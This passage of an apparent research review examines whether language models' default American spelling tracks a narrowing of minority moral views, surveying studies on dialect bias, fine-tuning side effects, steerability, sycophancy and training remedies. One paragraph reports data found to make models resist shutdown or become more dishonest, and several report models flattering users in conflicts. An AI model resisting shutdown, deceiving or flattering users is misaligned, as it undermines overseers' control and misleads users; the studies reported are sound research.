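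There is also reason to expect a small effect. Suppose that 30% of people who write *colour* and 40% of people who write *color* think gambling is wrong. A perfect text predictor with no other information about the writer would condemn gambling ten percentage points less often after *colour* than after *color*. If the prompt contained other clues to the writer's country, the spelling would make even less difference. A larger shift would mean that the model was stereotyping writers by their spelling.

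Even a small effect of the requested spelling on a model's moral views would complicate a spelling test. Suppose a researcher asks for an essay on gambling in British English, then scores both its spelling and its view. If the request changed both, the prompt would make the two scores correlate, and researchers could not learn from that correlation how training had treated minority views. They can avoid this by measuring spelling and moral views in separate conversations, and by asking each moral question in both spellings.

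Switching to another language is a much bigger change than switching spelling, and it did affect the moral judgments of older models. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave three models nine dilemmas in up to six languages. In one dilemma, an engineer must choose between fixing an urgent bug and officiating at a friend's wedding. ChatGPT's and Llama 2's judgments varied widely between languages, and GPT-4's varied less.

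Which languages produced similar judgments varied from model to model. English and Russian produced some of the most different judgments in GPT-4 and Llama 2, but fairly similar ones in ChatGPT. The models should have been more consistent if their judgments in each language simply reflected its speakers' values. Some of the variation may come from machine translation, or from the models' weaker command of Hindi and Swahili. Neither problem arises with British spelling, which every leading model reads easily.

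### Judging people by their dialect

Dialect can also affect a model's judgments about the person using it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writers. The models matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they also convicted these writers more often and sentenced them to death more often.

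Models trained on human feedback said more favourable things about Black people when asked directly, but they still judged dialect writers more harshly. A survey of a model's stated opinions would therefore miss this prejudice. Training changed what the models said about a moral subject but not how they reacted to a dialect, so measuring either one would have been a poor guide to the other. The models, which include GPT-2 and GPT-4, are now old.

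Jin and colleagues tested for a different kind of unfairness, whether the quality of a model's essays depends on the user's English. They had GPT-4 rewrite 518 essay questions in African American English, asked the same seven models to write the essays, and scored the results with an automatic marker. They conclude that quality differed for only one model, Alpaca. But by their own significance threshold, it differed between African American English and standard English for five of the seven. Two of those models scored higher with one dialect and three with the other, so there is no consistent penalty for dialect.

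The rewriting may explain some of these differences. In the published example, the standard version includes the instruction "use specific reasons to support your answer", while the dialect version ends with "Why you say that?" A model could reasonably write a less formal essay in reply to the second. Swapping *colour* for *color* doesn't change the instructions, so spelling is easier to vary on its own than dialect, though it is probably a weaker cue.

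### Training a model on a convention

Training a model on a naming convention can affect its wider behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give outdated names when asked to name a bird species. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the data, describes it as 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Although the training examples were only about birds, GPT-4.1 took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

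Training on British spelling might similarly make a model write as if it were British and so express more British opinions. But an obsolete bird name is much stronger evidence about a writer than *colour* is. Hardly anyone uses those names now, so a text containing them is probably old, and old texts differ from modern ones on almost everything. Hundreds of millions of people write *colour*, and they disagree about gambling, abortion and most other things. If the model learns only that the writer uses British spelling, the ten-point limit in the gambling example applies here too.

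No published study seems to have trained a model on British spelling and then measured its opinions. Guessing the result would be risky, because people are bad at predicting the side effects of training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers samples from 64 datasets and asked what behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A leading language model was right in 86%.

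Ye and colleagues also searched automatically for ordinary-looking data with unwanted effects, and found 6,575 datasets that produced one of eight behaviours, such as resisting being shut down. Most of their search methods used sets of only about 150 questions and answers. This shows that a small amount of innocent-looking text can change a model's behaviour on other subjects. It doesn't show that changing the spelling would do the same, because the search kept only the datasets that worked. Such effects also occur outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that a dataset of business skills had made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

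### Training a model on one side of a value

Researchers have done much more to measure the effects of training a value directly. Dierking and colleagues used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, and the set covers six cultural dimensions, including attitudes to hierarchy, uncertainty and enjoyment. For each dimension, they fine-tuned one copy of a model towards each side. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, and a third of the questions on other subjects, to see whether the effects would spread.

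They measured three things on the held-out questions. The default is how often the model takes the trained side when the prompt favours neither. Steerability is the share of questions on which it gives the right answer for *both* sides when told which to take. Recognition is the share on which it can identify both sides' answers. A model that ignores its instructions scores zero on steerability, and one that guesses scores about 25%.

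The table shows the results for Llama-3.1. It includes a second experiment with political questions from Pew surveys, where the two sides were the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Recognition training is a short extra round of fine-tuning on recognition questions alone. The starting defaults are 50% because each figure averages runs towards both sides.

| Questions | Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
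|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | Default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Cultural values | Steerability | 88% | 1% | 95% |
| Cultural values | Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Politics | Default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Politics | Steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Politics | Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |

The effects on cultural values spread almost completely to new subjects. On questions about work and family, which were not part of the training, the model took the trained side 99% of the time and could follow instructions for both sides on only 1% of questions. It had learned a general preference, such as one for individual choice over group loyalty, and applied it across subjects.

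The loss was smaller when the model answered in its own words. Another language model rated those answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 was full agreement with the requested side. When asked to argue against its training, Llama scored 6.3 before training and 5.1 after, still on the requested side of neutral.

#### Default and steerability respond differently to pressure

Dierking and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. When they tuned GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every strength they tried. Steerability stayed above 80% under the strongest penalty and fell below 25% under the weakest. Somebody who looked only at the default would have missed this difference.

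If spelling behaves the same way, a model's ability to write British English on request would be a better measure of how strongly it was trained than its default spelling. The test format also complicates this. In free-form answers from Llama models tuned by reinforcement learning, steerability fell during training, but it ended up lower under some of the stronger penalties than under the weakest.

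Disagreement among raters protected minority views only when the raters were almost evenly split. The researchers simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random share of the training questions. Under the weakest penalty, the default reached 92% with no reversals, 93% with a quarter reversed and 70% with 45% reversed. The tuning formula predicts near-unanimity even in the last case, if 55% of raters prefer the same side on every question. But each reward model was trained on at most 254 comparisons, and in the 55/45 case it favoured the majority side on only about two thirds of the questions. The tuned models stayed close to that figure. Real preference datasets are far larger, so a reward model trained on one would be more likely to detect a slight majority preference and exaggerate it.

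#### What recognition training restores

Recognition training restored steerability on cultural values without requiring the model to take a side. The default stayed at 92% or higher in ten of the twelve copies, but fell to 74% in a copy trained to value achievement and to 35% in one trained to favour the short term.

Dierking and colleagues do not claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability, and their political results are a good reason for caution. During one-sided training on politics, recognition rose from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. The prompts for the two tasks are also worded alike, so practice at one may simply have helped with the other. After recognition training, seven of the twelve copies put less than a fifth of their probability on the two permitted answer letters, which makes their scores less reliable. The other five put at least half there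 and still averaged 95% on steerability, so the recovery itself looks real. Each result comes from a single training run.

Two models with the same default spelling score could therefore differ in whether they can defend gambling on request, just because one developer had included a little text about who believes what. (Dierking and colleagues also propose a way of controlling the default itself, called stance-distribution matching.)

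### The same experiment with spelling

Researchers could repeat this experiment by varying the spelling in the training data. They would prepare three versions of a few thousand ordinary questions and answers, on subjects such as cooking and car repair, that differed only in regional spelling. One would use American spellings, one British, and one an even mix. They would then fine-tune a copy of the same model on each version. Since the versions have the same content, any consistent difference in the copies' moral views would have to come from the spelling.

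Instead of holding back work and family, the researchers would hold back whole classes of words, to test whether a model trained on *colour* and *honour* also writes *centre* and *catalogue*. Nielsen and colleagues found that T5 had learned British spelling mostly one word at a time, so spelling may spread less than Dierking and colleagues' cultural values did. At regular intervals, the researchers would measure the default, steerability and recognition, both for spelling and for a set of moral questions without regional words.

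If the British copy moved towards British public opinion and the American copy towards American opinion, the model would be using spelling as a clue to who is speaking, as GPT-4.1 apparently did with bird names. Spelling would then be a possible sign of national slant, but the result would be little evidence of whether minority views survive. If the British and American copies both lost minority views that the mixed copy kept, that would be direct evidence that narrowing a model's spelling itself narrows its opinions.

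A third possibility is that the moral views don't change at all. This would be the least surprising result, and it would not rule out a spelling test, because spelling could still predict the moral views without affecting them.

To test for a common cause, researchers would have to change the suspected cause. They could tune copies of one model on preference data containing both spelling differences and moral disagreements, varying the penalty between copies. This would test whether, as the tuning formula predicts, a weaker penalty amplifies both majority forms more if raters favour both.

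The reverse experiment would take little extra work. Anyone who repeats Dierking and colleagues' training could ask the finished models for long answers on unrelated subjects and count the British and American spellings. The training questions would need an even mix of the two spellings, or the models might learn a spelling along with the value.

These experiments need enough questions to detect a small effect. With 1,500 moral questions and one answer to each, the difference between two copies has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. A true difference of five points would show up about 80% of the time. British and American opinion may differ by no more than that on many questions, so the researchers should choose questions on which the two publics clearly disagree. They should also repeat each training run several times, because two runs on identical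 data can produce different models.

### Predicting one behaviour from another

If training on spelling did change a model's moral views, the next step would be to test whether the size of the change in spelling predicts the size of the change in moral views. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) show how to do this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. By varying the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings, they produced many versions of each model, some of which had learned the behaviour much more thoroughly than others.

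They then looked for a straight line between the two rates after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The line is

probit(rate on the new subject) = a + b × probit(rate on the trained subject)

As an invented example, let a be −0.5 and b be 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time, and raising the medical rate to 84% would raise the repair rate to 54%.

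In each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. To test whether the line could also predict a new model, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. These predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. One of the poor predictions was for OLMo 3, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine. The other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66, so a line fitted to them would have overestimated how much OLMo 3's behaviour would spread.

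The same method would suit spelling. The model's share of American spellings would replace the rate on the trained subject, and its share of majority moral views would replace the rate on the new subject. Researchers could also use amplification scores instead of probits and get almost the same result, because log-odds are about 1.6 to 1.8 times the probit between 5% and 95%, and subtracting a fixed baseline moves the line without changing its slope.

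However, Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the same behaviour on a new subject. Predicting moral views from spelling is likely to be harder, because it means predicting one behaviour from a different one. It would make sense to check first whether *-our* spellings predict *-re* spellings and whether views on gambling predict views on alcohol, since these are easier cases. If either prediction failed on a model left out of the fit, predicting views on gambling from *-our* spellings would probably fail too.

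Their results also suggest that a line that holds for one way of training might not hold for another. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, but changing which part of the model they trained could alter the line itself. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a flatter slope than training only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons, so the behaviour spread less. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. A line between spelling and moral views would therefore need testing on models trained in different ways, as well as on models of different sizes and families.

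## Remedies applied when the model is used: settings, prompts and rules for a default

Users can't retrain a finished model, but they can ask it for British spelling or for the case against gambling. The company that runs the model can also add a language setting, correct the spelling in its output, or write rules for what the model does when the user states no preference. Most of these remedies work better for spelling than for moral views, and some would do harm if a developer applied them to both.

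### Asking for a variety or a view

Nayeem and Rafiei asked each of their ten models 600 questions twice, once requesting an answer in "English" and once in "British English (en-GB)". For eight of the models, the table shows the percentage of answers that DIALIGN, the researchers' classifier, labelled American.

| Model | Encyclopedic, no request | Encyclopedic, British requested | Conversational, no request | Conversational, British requested |
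|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 46% | 68% | 38% |
| Falcon3 7B | 74% | 66% | 66% | 63% |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |
| Velvet 2B | 73% | 69% | 71% | 68% |

The request hardly changed the three smallest models' answers, and even the bigger models' answers weren't thoroughly British by this measure. When Nayeem and Rafiei validated DIALIGN on news, it labelled only about 10% of BBC passages American, whereas here it gave that label to at least 30% of every model's answers. Some of those labels may reflect phrases rather than spelling, since an answer can contain *colour* and otherwise follow American usage, as Nayeem and Rafiei warn.

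Asking for British English also seemed to have less effect in longer answers. In answers of up to 50 words, it lowered the average American score from 68% to 47%. In answers of more than 150 words, the score was 61% with or without the request. However, the researchers had asked for 50 words, and only StableLM and Velvet ever exceeded 103 words when asked for British English. These two models hardly responded to the request however long their answers were. The difference may therefore come from which models wrote long answers rather than from length itself. Asking GPT-4o for 50 words and then for 500 would be a better test.

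*VALUEFLOW* (2026) ran a similar trial with values. It asked ten models to answer 500 prompts as someone who held or rejected, strongly or slightly, one of 32 values. Gemma 3 27B, itself one of the ten, scored each answer from −10 to 10 by ranking it against reference texts. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 moved little, especially when asked to reject a value such as benevolence.

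The models that responded most to requests about values were not the ones that responded most to requests for British English. Gemma 3 27B was in the most responsive group for values, but of the seven bigger models it shifted least towards British English on both sets of questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the largest shifts towards British English on the encyclopedic questions, while its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, was among the least responsive on values. The overlap between the two sets of results is too small to estimate a correlation, but they don't support using spelling to predict how a model responds on values. A likely explanation is that developers train models to resist some moral requests, such as a request to reject benevolence, but have no reason to train them to resist British spelling.

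A model can also change its answers a lot when asked to take a group's moral view and still get that view wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's real opinions before and after the request, then subtracting the second distance from the first. Suppose 60% of a religious group disapproves of gambling, and a model condemns gambling in 40% of its answers by default but in 95% when asked to answer as a member of the group. The request moves the model from 20 points below the group's figure to 35 points above it, which exaggerates the group's disapproval and gives a score of −15. Spelling rarely has this problem, because someone who asks for British English wants *colour* every time.

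The reasons a model gives are another check on whether it has really adopted a view. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), GPT-4o rated how well models' reasons reflected the moral value they had been told to hold. Most ratings were around 4 out of 5, but those for deontology, a family of duty-based theories, were much lower. A short request may not be enough to convey a moral outlook that takes several forms.

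### Sampling values in proportion

Russo and colleagues tried to reproduce the full range of opinion without asking for any particular view. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, starts from the reasons people gave for their verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas.

1. Count how often people cited each of the 60 values, to get an overall distribution G₀.
2. For each topic, fit a distribution of values drawn from Dirichlet(10 × G₀). A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of proportions, and a number larger than 10 would keep each topic closer to the overall pattern.
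3. For each verdict needed, draw a few values at random from the topic's distribution and give each a weight.
4. Put these values and weights in the prompt, and ask the model for a verdict and a reason based on them.

A dilemma with 32 human verdicts gets 32 model verdicts, each based on its own draw of values. This reduced the average gap between models and people to 8 percentage points, from 22 for the best result without the method. On the most contested dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, down from 81.6%, compared with 35.2% of people's.

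Describing a person to a model was much less effective than supplying values. When Russo and colleagues told models to answer as Reddit users of a certain age and gender, the gap was 27 to 29 points, slightly wider than the gap for the GPT models without that instruction. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a leading psychological account of morality, didn't help either.

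The result for contested dilemmas is weaker evidence for the method than the 8-point average error across all dilemmas. In the most divided group, between 40% and 60% of people found the behaviour acceptable, so flipping a coin 32 times for each dilemma would miss their percentage by only about 8 points on average. The method clearly stopped the models from giving the same verdict nearly every time, but a coin would have done that too. The average across all dilemmas is a better test because it includes dilemmas where people mostly agree, and a coin would do badly on those.

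The values and the verdicts also came from the same forum, and G₀ included the reasons given for the dilemmas in the test. Each dilemma contributes little to G₀, so this overlap matters less than the reliance on a single community. Somebody would have to collect reasons from Indonesians before the method could represent Indonesian opinion.

Software could easily sample spelling in the same way, by asking for American English in a random three out of four conversations and British English in the rest. If the model followed these requests, its overall output would roughly match the proportions in its training text. But a reader in Leeds would get the wrong spelling most of the time. People who ask for moral advice also usually see only one answer, so Russo and colleagues suggest including several moral perspectives in it.

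### Settings and spelling converters

A language setting would suit the reader in Leeds better. According to Nayeem and Rafiei, ChatGPT and Claude both offer "English (US)" as a primary English setting. A British setting could add a request for British English to every prompt or pass the finished answer through a converter that replaces *color* with *colour*.

A spelling converter works because each spelling has a known partner with the same meaning, whether or not the model would ever have written *colour* itself. There are exceptions. A television *program* becomes a *programme* in Britain but a computer *program* does not, *Pearl Harbor* keeps its spelling, and a web page's code stops working if *color* becomes *colour*.

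The list also has to be right for each country. *Should LLMs, like, Generate How Users Talk?* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) used language models to convert American text into eight other national varieties of English. The models changed *eggplant* to *aubergine* for Australians, who say *eggplant*, and *organize* to *organise* for Canadians, who generally keep the *z*. They also often gave Filipinos British spellings, although Philippine English follows American spelling.

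A list of word replacements cannot restore a moral view. Changing "gambling is wrong" to "gambling is harmless" changes the sentence's claim, so the reasons that follow no longer support it. If an answer leaves out a minority view, there is no word to replace. Someone has to write the missing argument, and a model that has lost the ability to argue for that view may write it badly.

A converter would also defeat the purpose of a spelling test. A model that never wrote *colour* would get a perfect British score after conversion, but its moral views would be as narrow as before. Researchers would have to count spellings in the model's output before any software corrected it.

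Declaring a locale, such as "English (UK)", reveals little about a person, because tens of millions of people share it. But declaring a moral profile could reveal someone's religion or politics, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. A model may also be able to infer such views without a declaration. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 American students, about 90 queries each, and then had two models infer each student's political views. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

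A profile that consists only of group labels can also lead to stereotyping. Most Indonesians consider gambling morally unacceptable, but about one in ten do not, and a model that inferred their view from their country would misjudge them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way, to check that the model doesn't invent differences.

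Describing a group's values to a model works somewhat better than naming the group. *VALUEFLOW* built value profiles for 22 American demographic groups from 5% of the answers to a set of opinion surveys. With these profiles, Phi-4 predicted a group's most common answer 56% of the time, up from 51% with only the group's name. Qwen3 and GLM-4 improved by only two or three points. Because the target was the most common answer, a model could score 100% without predicting the answers of group members who disagreed.

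### Copying the user

A product could also have the model copy how the user writes instead of offering settings. This is uncontroversial for spelling, but Oh and colleagues question whether it should extend to dialect grammar. Their framework, DialectLLM (originally MDial), covers nine national varieties of English. Linguists and other native speakers rated how common grammatical features were in their variety and said whether a model should use each one when replying. They rejected up to 90% of the features, depending on the variety. For example, they all agreed that people often use *like* as a filler but that a model should not use it that way.

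Oh and colleagues tested this distinction by writing two versions of the same replies. Both used local spelling and vocabulary, but one had all the grammatical features that users might produce and the other had only those that the raters had approved for models. Other native speakers of six varieties then compared 100 pairs for each variety. On average, they preferred the restrained version in 81% of pairs and the fuller version in 4%. The restrained version was preferred in 99% of pairs for Irish English but only 53% for Indian English, where 41% of comparisons had no clear winner.

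This is good evidence that people don't want a model to imitate them clumsily, but weaker evidence that they don't want dialect. The fuller version uses so many dialect features that it can read like parody. One Australian reply about restaurants, for example, includes the phrase "here are, like, family-owned diners". Raters in a related comparison also had instructions saying that a model "generally should not" use nonstandard constructions. If the raters here had the same guidance, it would have favoured the restrained version. A fairer test would use each feature about as often as speakers of the dialect do in their own writing, and let those speakers decide what is appropriate.

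To copy a user's variety of English, a model must also recognise it. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified Canadian English in 33% of conversations and took it for American in 31%. A user who chooses a variety from a menu avoids this problem.

A model can correctly write *colour* to one user and *color* to another, but if it copies each user's moral view and tells both parties to a quarrel that they did nothing wrong, it may just be flattering them. Klem and Peters (2026) tested for this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 1,000 conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole, each told once from each side. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of conflicts when accessed through the developer API and in 43% when accessed through DeepSeek's consumer product.

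Some of this may not be flattery. The models could only judge whether the narrator was at fault, so a model that found nobody at fault would have to clear both sides. Still, the difference between the two ways of reaching DeepSeek shows that if researchers measured spelling through the programming interface and moral views in the consumer product, the two scores might not describe the same system.

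Studies that change who the model is talking to provide better evidence. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that seven models were more agreeable, or less willing to take a stance, when replying to a user than when assessing the same action or opinion independently. Jain and colleagues found that giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a summary of a student user's earlier conversations made it 45% more likely to give overly agreeable personal advice. The increase was 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

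Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Access to past conversations raised the ratings by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred the students' views correctly. Information about the user helps a model with spelling but can distort its answers about politics.

It is sometimes reasonable for a model to move towards a user's view. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) argues that because moral dilemmas have no verifiable answer, researchers should distinguish healthy revision from giving in. The model has a new fact to consider if a user adds that the gambler had promised to stop, but not if the user only repeats that gambling is wrong.

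A model that perfectly copied each user's views would also get a misleadingly good score. If its users resembled the population, its answers overall would match public opinion and its amplification would be zero, but minority views would appear only in answers to people who already held them.

### Rules for choosing a default

Many users will never change a setting or state a preference, so developers still need a default. Wikipedia's editors have long had to choose defaults for both spelling and contested views, and use different rules for each. Its Manual of Style ranks no national variety of English above another. An article normally keeps the variety it already uses, but one with strong ties to an English-speaking country uses that country's variety. Editors also prefer words that all varieties share, such as *glasses* instead of *spectacles* or *eyeglasses*.

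Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should represent each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of its popularity with the public or among editors. They should also attribute opinions to the people who hold them rather than state them as facts.

Neither rule would work in the other's place. If articles kept the moral view they started with, an article on gambling begun by an opponent would continue to condemn it. If they followed local opinion, an article on betting in Indonesia would condemn it and one on betting in Australia might not. If spelling followed the rule for viewpoints, an article could mix *color* and *colour* in the proportions found in its sources, or every article could use the most common spelling.

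The rules differ because a text needs one consistent spelling, while readers of an article on a contested question need to see the opposing views together. Any accepted spelling will do, so spelling can still vary between articles.

Weighting views by their coverage in reliable sources doesn't protect every minority view, however. A belief that a third of the public holds may barely appear in academic books. It is also harder to define a reliable source on whether gambling is wrong than on how many people gamble. A model that followed Wikipedia's policy could therefore still underrepresent minority views relative to a public survey.

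OpenAI's rules for contested questions resemble Wikipedia's. In the 2025 versions of its published guidelines, the *Model Spec*, the company tells its models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those with support from reliable sources, and to give each view attention according to its support. On most ethical questions, the models should explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but they should say plainly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. They should not become less objective because of a user's apparent opinions or identity, which rules out copying the user's moral views.

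Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. Anthropic warns against both false balance and flattening the world's diversity.

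Both companies give much less guidance on varieties of English. OpenAI tells its models to use spoken accents respectfully and without caricature. In one of Anthropic's examples, a business has asked for formal English and a customer writes in French. Neither document appears to have a rule for choosing between *colour* and *color*.

A model's default answer about abortion may follow a written rule, while a default to *color* is more likely a by-product of training. It is fairer to compare how models respond to requests, because a developer that wants its model to make the strongest case for a view it doesn't hold should also want it to write good British English when asked.

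## Remedies applied in training: data, annotators and objectives

Prompts and settings can only draw on what a model can still produce. A developer who controls training can also change the text the model learns from, the people who judge its answers, or the objective used to train it on those judgments. Researchers have tried all three kinds of remedy, but have rarely applied the same one to both language and moral views.

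### Rebalancing the training text

If a model favors American spelling because its training text contains more of it, the obvious remedy is to balance the spellings in that text. Nielsen and colleagues tried this on T5. They took the sentences in the British National Corpus that contained a word from their list of spelling pairs and made two copies of each, one with only American spellings and one with only British. They then fine-tuned T5 on almost all of the resulting 954,238 sentences and repeated their word-pair test. The table shows how often the model chose the American spelling of the second word.

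| First word | Position of second word | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Adjacent | 86% | 66% |
| British | Adjacent | 39% | 44% |
| American | Ten words later | 83% | 69% |
| British | Ten words later | 48% | 43% |

Averaged over the four rows, the American share fell from 64% to about 56%, so T5's default became more balanced. But its spelling also became less consistent. When the two words were adjacent, an American first word raised the chance of an American second word by 47 percentage points before fine-tuning and by only 22 after. This is odd, because every sentence in the new corpus was spelled consistently.

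The copying method may explain this. The original corpus has about 74,000 pairs of listed words that share a sentence, so at most one in six of the copied sentences can contain two such words. The remaining sentences appeared once with each spelling and were otherwise identical, which would teach a model that the surrounding words do not predict the spelling. A developer could avoid this by leaving British and American documents intact and changing how often each kind appears in training.

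Nayeem and Rafiei similarly suggest sampling web text by region, using web addresses that end in *.uk*, *.in* or *.ng* and information about the publisher, since an address alone is not a reliable sign of how somebody writes. They also suggest extending a tokenizer's vocabulary to cover British forms that it splits into three or more pieces. Both proposals are untried, and Nayeem and Rafiei leave retraining on rebalanced data to future work.

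Regional sampling would probably affect a model's moral views too, because Indian and Nigerian websites contain local opinions as well as local spellings, whereas the copied sentences differed only in spelling. It might make the model's views less American, but it would do little for a view that is in the minority everywhere. The tokenizer proposal has no counterpart for moral views, because a tokenizer can split *gambling is wrong* as easily as *gambling is harmless*.

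### Upsampling a moral view

Nobody seems to have rebalanced training text specifically to protect a minority moral view. Doing so would probably have some effect, since Bhatia and colleagues found that a model quickly takes on the slant of its fine-tuning text. Suppose 80% of the passages about gambling in a corpus condemn it and the rest defend it. To reduce the condemning share to 60%, a developer would have to lower the ratio from 4:1 to 1.5:1, which means showing the model each passage that defends gambling about 2.7 times as often.

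Repeating, in the training data, passages that defend gambling adds no new arguments. If most of them came from casino advertisements, the model would learn to defend gambling the way a casino does. A word list is enough to identify British spellings, but somebody has to sort passages about gambling by the view they express, including those that condemn casinos but see no harm in a church raffle.

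The target share is harder to justify than the sorting. Nielsen and colleagues gave each spelling half of the sentences. That matches neither T5's training text nor any count of English writers, but an even split is easy to defend when both spellings are accepted. It would be absurd for the question of whether slavery was acceptable. For gambling, a survey could supply a figure, but the developer has to choose which country's survey to use unless a regulator or some public process does.

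### Dialect data and models of communities

For most dialects, there is too little text to upsample. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023) generates more by using rules based on 189 linguistic features to convert standard American English into 50 English dialects. The researchers first tested leading systems for question answering, translation and semantic parsing (turning sentences into formal instructions), which did significantly worse on nonstandard dialects. They then added converted text to the training data, and existing systems performed better on dialect. They also worked with native speakers of Chicano and Indian English to produce authentic versions of a question-answering test.

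A model can cope with dialect by understanding it, without having to write it. A model that learned to write a dialect from text converted into it by rules might produce a caricature, since such rules can garble the dialect, as they did in Mire and colleagues' tests of reward models.

Developers can train an adapter on dialect text instead of mixing that text into the main training data. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, and training it leaves the original model unchanged. One model could then have an adapter for each dialect.

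In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used a technique of this kind for opinions. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on six collections of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media posts. Each copy represents a community and comments on the user's question. A larger model then summarises all the comments, chooses the one that best fits a requested perspective, or calculates its answer probabilities separately for each comment and averages them, weighted by each community's share of the population.

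The weighted average does not exaggerate majorities as preference tuning does. Suppose that a fifth of the population belongs to a community in which 90% condemn gambling, and that 30% of everyone else does. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%, the same as the share in the whole population. In practice, the community models brought answers closer to surveys from around the world without matching them. ChatGPT's average distance from the surveys fell from 0.435 to 0.316, where 0 is a perfect match.

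Among the seven countries that Feng and colleagues list separately, the United States improved most and Nigeria least, as one would expect from community models based mainly on American text. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7%, and a similar model for Asia reduced it by 5.2% for Japan and India. These additions didn't require retraining the main model or worsen the match with unrelated countries, which is an advantage for a group that developers have overlooked.

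When the larger model summarised the community models' comments, its answer reflected only about half of them. It also writes the answer in its own words, so a community's dialect would probably disappear even if its opinion survived. Nobody seems to have tested the design with dialect. Somebody also has to decide which communities get a model, and Feng and colleagues warn that hateful groups might want one.

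### Training dialect and values together

In *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on both the dialects and the values of Egypt and Morocco. They started from Qwen2.5-3B and used a much larger model, Command R+, to write most of the new text. Command R+ translated 5.5 million educational articles into each dialect. It also wrote stories, essays, reviews and conversations in the voice of invented Egyptians and Moroccans, using 1,200 character descriptions based on real people's answers to the World Values Survey. The subjects and idioms came from local news, proverbs and television dialogue.

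The model got better at both reading and writing the dialects. Its accuracy on a reading test was 73% in Egyptian Arabic and 70% in Moroccan Arabic, compared with 51% and 41% for Qwen's own assistant of the same size. When it translated lines from local television, its score for overlap with human translations rose from 9.9 to 22.0 out of 100 for Egyptian and from 4.2 to 12.3 for Moroccan.

For values, the researchers turned World Values Survey questions into a multiple-choice test with 13 categories. NileChat scored higher than Qwen in every category except religious values and postmaterialism for Morocco, and political participation and postmaterialism for Egypt. (Postmaterialism is the priority people give to self-expression over economic and physical security.)

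The improvement in values is less impressive because the characters and the test came from the same survey. The scoring also favours majority answers. A model's score on each question is the percentage of respondents who chose the same answer as the model. If Egyptians split 60/40 on a question, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 60. A model that gives each answer as often as Egyptians do scores 52 on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). NileChat could therefore have moved closer to the typical Egyptian while losing the views of Egyptian minorities.

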